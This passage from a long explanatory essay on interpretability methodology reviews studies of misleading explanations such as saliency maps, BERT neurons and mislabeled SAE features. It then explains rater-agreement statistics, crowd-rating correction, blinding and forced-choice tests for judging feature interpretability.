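| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
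| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Everyday objects, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

In all six rows, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The explanations carried some information, since participants always believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but in three rows the gap was about 5 points or less. The correlation between participants' confidence and whether the GradCAM heatmap fell on the object was close to zero.

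Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the agreement task can't establish it. The task had no group without explanations, because with the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. People who tend to say yes would have produced similar numbers. Interpretability researchers might also do better than members of the public who spent 7 to 14 minutes on the whole study.

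Across the studies, participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 after the task, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. After seeing their scores, they lowered the rating to 3.5. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

### Leavitt and Morcos on illusory progress

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that reliance on intuition was producing "illusory progress" across the field. They said researchers too often assumed that a method's output reflects the model and that the examples shown are typical. Striking pictures added to the problem, in their view, because people feel they understand what they see whether or not the pictures are accurate. They compared visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people find their own preoccupations in an inkblot.

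Leavitt and Morcos used saliency maps and single neurons as their two case studies. Researchers can have software generate an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, but the result can mislead them. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random static. The software may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice.

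Leavitt and Morcos also doubted that readable neurons matter as much as they seem to. In 2017 researchers found a neuron in a text-prediction model that tracked whether a piece of writing was positive or negative. Others later removed the neuron, and the model still detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos had trained image networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some classes much more than others. Most of these networks performed about as well with less selectivity, and some performed better.

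The labels may still be correct, and the sentiment neuron may track sentiment just as its discoverers said. But a clear label doesn't show that the model depends on the neuron. Removing a neuron can understate its importance if other neurons carry the same information, as the paper acknowledges. Leavitt and Morcos recommended studying patterns spread across many neurons rather than single neurons, as researchers later did with SAEs.

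Their main remedy was to write hypotheses that could fail. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function cannot fail, because nobody has said what would count against it. They develop it into a more specific claim, for example about neurons that respond to curves. If the network depends on these neurons, removing them should lower its accuracy on round objects, and removing the more selective ones should do more damage. If the network relies instead on a direction spread over many neurons, removing that direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron, so the experiment can favor one account over the other.

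Like Olah and Jermyn, Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the place to start. The two pairs disagree about the value of a single good example. Olah and Jermyn think one detailed and surprising structure can be a discovery, while Leavitt and Morcos argue, in effect, that showing something exists rarely tells us whether the network needs it.

### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) gives a clear example of a misleading neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers read the sentences that most activated the neuron, number 221, in each of three datasets. They found a clear pattern in each dataset, but it was a different pattern each time. A team with only one of the datasets would have found a label that fit its sentences well and had no sign that the label didn't fit the other two.

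To find out how common such patterns were, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of sentences without telling them where each set came from. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for 25 neurons, others contained those for 33 random directions in BERT's activation space, and 29 contained random sentences. Annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons, 82 percent of the random directions and 14 percent of the random sets.

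The 14 percent is a rough estimate of how often people see a pattern where there is none. The other two figures are much higher, so most of the patterns the annotators saw were really in the sentences. But they saw patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, and there is no reason to think BERT represents a concept with a randomly chosen direction. The paper traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The rest of the illusion comes from the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English.

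The annotators were blinded and correctly described most of what they saw, so confirmation bias is not needed to explain this result. The error comes afterward, when a researcher concludes that a pattern in one dataset's top-activating sentences is what the neuron represents.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, extends the worry from pictures and examples to statistics. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A brain scan is divided into many small volumes, and if researchers test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will appear to respond by chance.

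Someone who browses feature pages for good examples runs the same risk. If people see a pattern in 14 percent of random sets of sentences, a researcher who read 4,096 pages of random sentences would see one on more than 500 of them.

The paper's counterpart to the salmon is a BERT model with random weights. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis finds parts of the model's activations that correlate with whether the review is positive. A standard correction for the number of tests easily fixes this. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, are a harder case. A probe can do far better than guessing on a random network, and no correction for the number of tests will remove the effect, because it is real. Words such as "wonderful" and "dull" are in the input, and enough of that information passes through the random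 layers for a probe to find it, much as the bird's outline came through in the saliency maps.

*Dead Salmons* therefore proposes comparing the trained model with randomized copies of itself. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the trained model and $T_b$ is its score on copy $b$. The numerator counts the copies that score at least as well as the real thing, plus one. Even 20 copies can give a value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not be expensive.

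With 100 randomized copies, the three kinds of probe gave quite different results. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomized copies at any layer. It could distinguish part-of-speech probes only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. On the small language model Pythia-160m, it reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45 before the first layer, where 1 would be perfect prediction. By the last layer, this had fallen to about 0.38 with randomized layers and risen slightly with trained ones. The model therefore appears to learn something about geography, but much less than the raw score suggests. SAEs can also yield readable features from random networks.

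The broader proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a survey. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q_{\text{model}},\, q_e)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen mix of questions, $q_{\text{model}}$ is the model's true answer to question $q$, $q_e$ is the answer the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference.

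A toy example shows why it matters which questions a circuit is tested on. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B predicts every output perfectly, so a researcher who finds A first can report zero error and still have missed half the mechanism. Testing what happens when A is forced to 0 while the input is 1 reveals the omission. The circuit containing only A predicts 0, but the network outputs 1 because B is still 1.

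This makes a researcher's judgment easier to see but does not remove it. The paper concedes that researchers can still choose questions that favor their preferred explanation, although readers can see which questions they chose. The proposal exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn could accept most of the proposal with that exemption.

### Coffee and coffins

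*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that people can use those features to steer a model. The researchers were outside Anthropic and had no access to Claude's internals, so they used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

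The basic results held up. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active in sentences more closely related to coffee. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened the feature and prompted the model with "My favorite drink is", the continuation changed from a margarita to coffee. Features for regret, for lists and for phrases such as "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

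Some feature labels did not match what activated the features. A feature in a later layer, labeled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A feature labeled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on a photographer's exposure settings, and one labeled as being about climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

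The labels also distinguished poorly between similar features. One layer had five features whose labels mentioned coffee or something close to it, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The team chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on each list. If the labels were informative, each feature should have been the most active on its own list, but this happened for only two lists.

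The steering results are harder to interpret. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the model's stated favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. A pigeon feature led the model to name the American robin as an example of a bird. But the published comparison shows only one passage for each setting, and almost any disturbance might change a model's answer from one sport to another.

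Ronge and colleagues say that they chose examples and lacked the resources for a representative sample, so we can't use their study to estimate what share of labels are wrong. They argue that a few easily found failures are worrying enough if people want to use the method where safety is at stake. That concern is reasonable, but a language model wrote the labels, so the errors are not evidence that people misread these features. A person could easily have made the same mistake with "coff", since "coffee" is much more common than "coffin" and would probably fill the top of the page.

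### What careful inspection could have caught

A defender of inspection can reply that these cases count only against particular methods. Guided Backpropagation was a poor way to make maps, and o4-mini wrote some poor labels. Adebayo and colleagues hoped that readers would not take their paper as "a verdict on existing methods", and some of the methods they tested passed. *Dead Salmons* responds to this argument that many of the improvements so far, such as comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case.

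Defenders of inspection are partly right about the coffee labels. Ronge and colleagues found the errors largely by writing sentences and looking at which words activated the feature. Any careful person could have caught the errors this way, but only if they thought to try "coffin", and people seldom think of such words unless they are trying to prove the label wrong.

With both BERT and Guided Backpropagation, researchers could see well enough but had nothing to compare their observations with. The patterns they saw in BERT were real within one dataset, so reading that dataset carefully would not have helped, but reading a second one would have exposed the problem at once. Similarly, nobody could have found the fault in Guided Backpropagation by studying only maps from trained networks, but comparing the original map with one from a randomized network makes it obvious.

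The sentiment probes are different because they gave researchers nothing to inspect by eye. Their accuracy on the trained model was above chance, and only comparison with the randomized copies showed how little of that accuracy was due to training.

HIVE's results are the hardest to blame on bad methods. GradCAM had passed the randomization tests, yet participants who saw its heatmaps still believed about two thirds of the wrong predictions about birds. These errors don't necessarily mean the heatmaps were wrong, because a heatmap shows which parts of the image supported the model's answer, and a model can use the right parts and still misidentify the bird.

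## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers can check one person's judgment by comparing it with another person's. With a single rater, such as Jermyn in Anthropic's 2023 study, nobody can tell how much of each score came from the feature and how much from the rater.

It helps to write a score as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + f_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives feature $i$, and $\mu$ is the average score. The other terms are how much clearer than average the feature is ($f_i$), how generous the rater is ($r_j$), and everything else, such as a lapse of attention ($e_{ij}$). With one rater, there is only one score per feature, so we can't separate these terms. If the same rater scored the features again a month later, the differences would give some idea of $e_{ij}$. But a generous rater would be generous both times, and a rater who was sure that "coff" meant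 coffee would probably still be sure.

### Four measures

Raw agreement is the share of features on which two raters give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{features with the same verdict}}{\text{all features rated}}$$

This is easy to understand, but two people who ignored the features and tossed coins would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa allows for such luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

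The first rater puts a share $a_k$ of the features in category $k$, and the second puts a share $b_k$ there. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often they would agree if they each assigned categories at random at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. It suits two raters who sort features into categories. For ordered scales, a weighted version treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction for chance to several raters.

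Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same feature, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of feature. For yes-or-no verdicts, the disagreement is 0 if the two ratings match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, researchers usually use the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits crowdsourced studies in which each worker sees only a few items.

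The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores such as Jermyn's. A common version, ICC(2,1), uses the variances of the terms in the sum above:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between features. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 from feature to feature, 1 from rater to rater, and 1.5 for everything else. The variances are then 9, 1, and 2.25, so the ICC is 9/12.25, or 0.73. Averaging three raters' scores divides the last two variances by three and raises the ICC to 0.89. Researchers can also apply the ICC to automated scores, a use discussed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

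Papers sometimes report an ordinary correlation between raters, which is a weaker standard than agreement. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blinded language models rated the coherence of features from 1 to 5, and the rank correlation between judges was 0.74. The judges put the features in much the same order, but one judge could have scored every feature a full point lower without changing the correlation.

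### Ninety percent agreement and a kappa of 0.23

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 features have a clear meaning.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Rater A: no | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 features, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each says yes 93 percent of the time, which gives

$$p_e = 0.93 \times 0.93 + 0.07 \times 0.07 = 0.87$$

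$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.23$$

Two people who each said yes to 93 of the 100 features at random would be expected to agree on 87. These raters agreed on 90, only 3 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 13. If they had instead agreed that 45 features were clear and 45 were unclear, and still disagreed on the other 10, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

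Rater A rejected seven features, and rater B rejected only two of those. A researcher who wanted to know which features to distrust would get quite different lists from the two raters. Agreement is also low by other statistics, with an alpha of 0.24 and an ICC of 0.23 (coding yes as 1 and no as 0).

If 93 percent of the features really are clear, careful raters should say yes to nearly all of them, and kappa can seem unfair because it discounts most of that agreement as chance. Raw agreement is the right measure for someone who wants to know how often a second rater would overturn a verdict, which here is one time in ten. Kappa is better for judging whether the raters can tell clear features from unclear ones, but it is unstable with so few rejections. If the raters had both rejected just two of the ten features they split on, kappa would have doubled to 0.46. It is therefore best to publish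 the whole table.

Ratings on a numerical scale can mislead in the same way. When nearly all ratings fall on two or three neighboring values, raters will usually be within one point of each other, even if their ratings carry almost no information about which features are clearer.

### What interpretability papers report

Many papers give readers no way to calculate any of these figures. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention layer outputs. Two of them inspected 30 random features from each SAE together and decided whether each feature had a clear explanation. They applied a strict standard, looking for a pattern in all 20 top-activating examples as well as in weaker ones. Across the layers of GPT-2 Small, they judged an average of 80 percent of features interpretable.

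Two people working together may catch each other's mistakes, but they produce one verdict, so we can't calculate how often they would have disagreed. Kissane and colleagues do report confidence intervals, such as 41 to 77 percent for the lowest-scoring layer, which scored 60 percent. These intervals account for sampling variation in the 30 features they drew, but not for errors in the verdicts, which they warn they expect in both directions.

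Separate ratings would have helped only if the researchers had pooled them across layers. In three layers, they accepted 29 of the 30 features. If each researcher had rejected one feature in such a layer, kappa would have been 1 if they chose the same feature and −0.03 if they chose different ones. Pooling the study's 14 SAEs would have given 420 features and a much steadier kappa.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random SAE features 52.8, and the SAE features that had the largest effect on a classifier of people's professions 81.5. The paper reports no measure of agreement between raters. An average of 52.8 could mean that all the raters scored the features near 50, or that half gave them 95 and the other half about 10.

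In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what output the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. A language model scores the description of the connection from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass. To check those scores, two researchers who knew SAEs well rated 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's.

The system's pass decisions matched the first researcher's on 38 of the 40 features and the second's on 37. Both figures measure agreement between a person and the system, not between people. The researchers matched each other on 37 features, with a kappa of 0.83. Together, the three counts imply that there was exactly one feature on which both researchers overruled the system.

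Raw agreement here was 92.5 percent, barely higher than in the invented example, but kappa was far higher because of how the sample was chosen. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, so the raters had many descriptions to reject, and chance agreement was about 0.57 instead of 0.87. This is a good test of whether raters can tell strong descriptions from weak ones. On an ordinary sample, where most descriptions pass, kappa would probably have been lower.

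The two researchers agreed less when they judged whether a feature's input and output had the same meaning, different but connected meanings, or no connection. They agreed on 70 percent of features, with a kappa of 0.58, which implies chance agreement of about 0.29. If both had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would be at least one third, so their proportions must have differed. This disagreement bears on one of the paper's main findings, that input and output differ in meaning for 70.7 percent of the features it could describe reliably, because a language model assigned the labels behind that figure using the same three categories.

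Other researchers report only how well a model matches people. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted when 30 SAE features would be active, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made the same prediction 97.3 percent of the time. But the scores calculated from the people's predictions and the model's had a correlation of only 0.74. This could happen if most of the passages were easy, because everyone would get those right and the differences in score would depend on the few hard ones.

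### Combining noisy ratings

Crowdsourcing makes it affordable to have several raters, but many of them will be careless or confused. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) simplified the task and then corrected for rater errors. They later revised the work as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

In earlier crowd studies, workers usually saw a neuron's top-activating images and judged whether a description fit them. A neuron described as detecting lizards could pass that test even if it didn't respond to most lizards. In the new studies, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk see a description and 15 images and mark the images that match it, without seeing how active the neuron was. Software then calculates the correlation between their marks and the neuron's activations, so nobody has to judge whether the neuron is interpretable.

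Labeling all 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to oversample images that are likely to be informative. They then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This method cuts the number of images they need by a factor of about 13.

The workers were wrong about 23 percent of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a worker with that error rate would mark about 8 of them, along with 228 images that have no lizard.

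Several raters can label each image, and the obvious way to combine them is a majority vote. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. If $s$ of $m$ raters say yes, each rater errs with probability $\eta$, and the concept has a probability $\beta$ of being present before anyone looks, then

$$P(\text{present} \mid s) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^s\eta^{m-s}}{\beta(1-\eta)^s\eta^{m-s} + (1-\beta)\eta^s(1-\eta)^{m-s}}$$

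The table shows the results for three raters when $\beta$ is 5 percent. The last column instead uses 13 percent, the error rate the researchers estimated from a smaller test in the 2025 version.

| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Probability if raters err 23% of the time | Probability if raters err 13% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Present | 66% | 94% |
| 2 | Present | 15% | 26% |
| 1 | Absent | 1.5% | 0.8% |
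| 0 | Absent | 0.1% | 0.02% |

When two of three raters say yes, the majority vote counts the concept as present, although it is probably absent. At the higher error rate, the concept's presence is still quite uncertain even when all three say yes. The method therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the raters' error rate, which requires some images with known answers. The researchers used the labels from ImageNet, a standard image collection, as those answers.

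This way of combining ratings cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. Together with the choice of images, it cut the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. In a test on 10 neurons, the researchers expected the estimated correlations to be off by roughly 20 to 25 percent at that budget.

Agreement between the workers in *Beyond Top Activations* was low. Its appendix reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.395 in the test, where the descriptions were clear ImageNet categories, and 0.274 and 0.191 for the two image models in the main study. Three of the authors reached 0.774 on the test neurons. The researchers attributed the low agreement partly to poor-quality responses and partly to ambiguity in the task and poor descriptions. One automatic method sometimes produced the description "Undetermined Selectivity", which gives workers little basis for agreeing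 on which photographs match.

The researchers also tried replacing the fixed 5 percent starting probability with SigLIP's own estimate for each image, which made the results more accurate in their tests. In the main study, Linear Explanations came first either way, but SigLIP's estimates may have exaggerated its lead because the method itself uses labels from a SigLIP model to write its descriptions. On one of the two image models, its average correlation rose from 0.10 with the fixed probability to 0.25 with SigLIP's estimates, and its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant only with SigLIP's estimates.

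### Errors that raters share

The formula above assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If all three workers think newts are lizards, their three yeses on a picture of a newt provide no more evidence than one, and the 66 percent in the table should be 15 percent. The researchers tried a version of the formula in which some images are harder than others, which allows for some shared error, but it did slightly worse. They aren't certain why, but suggest that even nine ratings per image may be too few to estimate how hard each image is. They also point out that combining ratings cannot supply knowledge that no rater has, so crowds may favor simple descriptions over ones that need expertise.

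Kappa, alpha and the ICC cannot detect errors that raters share. They correct for chance agreement, but raters who make the same mistake for the same reason agree more often than they would by chance, so their shared error raises the score.

The "crowdworkers" who labeled features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* were machine learning researchers recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, a group interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this choice influenced the results and that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. They also noticed that raters often made the mistake of labeling features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooking grammar, such as "plural nouns". If all the raters had written "text about politics" for a feature that responds to plural nouns, they would have agreed perfectly on a wrong label.

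A more varied panel could catch some of these errors. A linguist might notice the plurals, and a programmer might recognize a fragment of code that looks like noise to everyone else. Such a panel would probably have a lower kappa than a group of colleagues, but its disagreements would be worth examining. It would also need to be fairly large. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports research finding that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion takes many more raters on fewer items.

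But even a varied panel can only judge the examples it is shown. Liu and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B for which the public website Neuronpedia had 45 examples, most of them showing the English word "the". Any group of raters, even one with Italian speakers, would probably have agreed on "the" as the label. The agent instead ran nearly every token in the model's vocabulary through the model. The feature was active on 22 tokens, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. They included "InThe" and the Italian "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the". Related words in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew suggested that the feature had to do with being in something.

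The new display was also incomplete. One label the agent proposed, Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", passed its two activation tests perfectly, even though it leaves out the English examples that fill the public page. For another feature, the scan of single tokens found no activity until the agent put "Despite" in front of each token. It then found 39 tokens that activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless".

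Researchers could measure how much the displayed examples affect raters' labels by showing half the raters the usual page and the other half a different set of examples, then comparing agreement within each half with agreement between the halves. The same design would work for an intruder task, in which raters pick out the example that doesn't belong. If raters agree within each half but not between the halves, the choice of examples determines the label.

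## Blinded ratings and forced-choice tests

Raters can also agree because they all know what a study is supposed to find. Five people who believe in SAEs may all favor SAE features over neurons if each item is labeled with its method. To prevent this, researchers can hide the labels or replace the rating with a task that has a right answer.

### What to hide from a rater

Blinding usually means hiding the method or condition that produced an item. A rater who knows that a page comes from a new kind of SAE may look harder for a pattern than they would on a page from the old kind. Jermyn rated features and neurons blind in this sense in 2023 but, as a co-author of the paper, knew the hypothesis. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, say that a blind observer should ideally not know the study's purpose or expected outcome either. That is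 hard to arrange for feature ratings, because the people who are best at reading feature pages mostly work on SAEs.

Raters should not see existing scores, because a score, like an earlier label, would give them an opinion before they read the page. They should not see each other's answers either, because agreement means little if one rater has copied another. Liu and colleagues hid both from the two researchers who checked their system.

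Blinding can fail even when the names are removed. *Rigor Me This*, a guide to reporting laboratory studies, gives the example of a drug solution that an experimenter can recognize by its color or smell. Feature pages can also reveal their source. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens and never has a negative activation, while a neuron may be active on a large share of tokens and take either sign. Anyone who knows this could tell the two apart at a glance from a chart of activations. Omitting the chart and putting all activations on one scale would help, but would also remove information that a rater might need.

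Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess which condition they are rating. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a trial in which LeLaurin and colleagues asked assessors to guess each participant's group. The guesses were significantly associated with the actual allocation, perhaps because participants had mentioned the help they were getting. Guesses about whether a page of examples comes from an SAE feature or a neuron would be harder to interpret. If features really are clearer than neurons, a rater who guesses "feature" whenever the page makes sense will often be right even if the blinding worked. Researchers would do better to ask for the guess before the rater reads the examples, or to ask what the guess was based on.

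### How much blinding changes results

Biologists and medical researchers have measured what happens when observers are not blind. Holman and colleagues describe an early experiment in which students recorded how well rats ran a maze. Some students believed their rats were bred to run mazes well, and others believed theirs were bred to run them badly. The rats were ordinary animals assigned at random, but the first group recorded better performance.

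Holman and colleagues also compared 83 pairs of similar evolutionary biology experiments, with one blind and one nonblind experiment in each pair. The nonblind experiment reported the larger effect in 53 pairs, and effects were about 27 percent larger on average without blinding. That estimate had wide uncertainty, and because the comparison was observational, the nonblind studies may have differed in other ways. Three earlier clinical analyses avoid part of this problem because blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 27, 36 and 68 percent.

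The clinical evidence is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, reports a ratio that is 1 when blinding makes no difference and lower when unblinded assessors make a treatment look better. The ratio was 1.01 where researchers had pooled objective and subjective outcomes and 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, though the latter comes from a single analysis. This fits the idea that blinding matters most where assessors have to use judgment. But *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 1.01 for subjective outcomes when the question was whether a drug did harm. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, reports moderate-certainty evidence from comparisons within the same trial, and low-certainty evidence from comparisons between trials, that a lack of blinding exaggerates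 a treatment's benefit.

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behavior, lists four conditions that make observations more prone to bias: a poorly defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest in the result. Feature rating meets most of them, since "interpretable" is poorly defined, the judgment is subjective, and the rater has often helped to build the method. The 27 percent figure can't be carried over to features, but researchers could measure the effect directly by telling half of their raters which method produced each page. A bias of that size could easily determine which of two kinds of SAE is rated more interpretable.

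Particle physicists go further and blind the people who analyze the data. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes the hidden signal box, a technique for finding rare events. The physicists know in advance which measurements would count as a signal, and they hide any events with those measurements until they have settled how to select events and estimate the background. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the practice began when Luis Alvarez noticed how many corrections and choices went into one group's claim to have found free quarks. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

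Blind analysis works only if the physicists accept the result they see after unblinding. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) treats an analysis as fully blind only if nobody changes a step after seeing the result. It also describes a compromise in which physicists look at a small, unblinded part of the data to decide on the analysis, then leave that part out of the final result.

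Some physicists think blinding does more harm than good. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that it can severely hamper the search for systematic errors and hide unexpected events, all to solve a problem that may not exist. This concern fits with Olah and Jermyn's view that researchers should look at rich data before deciding what to measure. A compromise would suit interpretability well. A team could read a few hundred features freely, write its rubric and exclusion rules, and then give outside raters a fresh sample.

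### Two blinded comparisons of SAEs

In each of two studies from 2024, researchers first showed that a new SAE design reconstructed a model's activations well without using more features. They then used blinding to test whether the features were still as easy to interpret.

Standard SAE training penalizes large activations, which makes the SAE underestimate how active its features are. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) introduced the Gated SAE, which determines whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. Five raters judged 150 features from SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 from SAEs trained on Gemma-7B. Half of the features came from Gated SAEs and half from standard ones. The raters saw the features in random order, wrote an explanation for each if they could find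 one, and rated whether it was interpretable as Yes, Maybe or No.

Each rater judged equal numbers of Gated and standard features from the same layers and the same parts of the model. The researchers could therefore compare ratings in 171 matched pairs, where a rater's generosity applied to both features and canceled out. But each feature had only one rater, so the study could not measure how much raters agreed.

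With No counted as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. If Gated features were no more interpretable, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about 6 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable, but could not say they were better.

Judging roughly by the interval's width, the study would have detected a true advantage of 0.2 points about four times in five at the usual 5 percent threshold. An advantage of that size is equivalent to one feature in ten going from No to Yes. The study would have detected a true advantage of 0.13, the size observed, only about half the time, so it was too small to settle whether Gated features are slightly better. It is stronger evidence that they are not worse, because the interval's lower end is zero.

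The paper reports one lapse in blinding, in which a debugging problem led raters to see features from Gemma's attention layers separately and know where they came from. This should not have affected the comparison much, since that batch included both designs. Differences between the designs could have revealed more. A Gated SAE cuts off weak activations, while standard SAEs tend to have many of them, so a rater who knew this and could see the weakest activations might have worked out which design a feature came from.

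*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compared Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the model Gemma 2 9B. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the most active features. JumpReLU SAEs, which the paper introduced, set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, in random order, giving 405 ratings, 135 for each design. They saw examples from the full range of the feature's activations and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether it was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it had one meaning. The three designs received similar shares of each answer.

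With a sample of this size, the true shares could differ by a fair amount even though the observed shares are similar. If about half of the ratings for a design were Yes, the 95 percent interval around that share would extend about 8 percentage points each way. A simple comparison of two designs would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points between the true shares. Matching the ratings by rater and layer, as in the Gated study, might have made smaller differences detectable. The results make a large loss of interpretability unlikely, but the study could have missed a loss of 5 or 10 points.

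The summary information shown to raters could also have hinted at which type of SAE a feature came from, because JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that are active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do. But such features made up less than 0.06 percent of any SAE, so a random sample of 405 would probably contain none. This helps keep the ratings blind, but it also means they probably don't cover these very frequent features, which the researchers report tend to be less interpretable. The researchers also say it is unclear how well such ratings track what makes an SAE useful.

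### Tasks that a rater can fail

A blinded rater can still say yes to every feature, and nothing in the task reveals when the rater has found meaning in a meaningless feature or missed a real pattern. In a forced-choice test, the participant must pick one of several items and the researcher knows which is correct, so a tendency to say yes doesn't improve the score.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced a forced-choice test for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into themes. Researchers had usually judged the themes by reading the top words. Chang and colleagues instead took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to pick it out. Most people can see at once that "apple" is the intruder among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and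 "cow". With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

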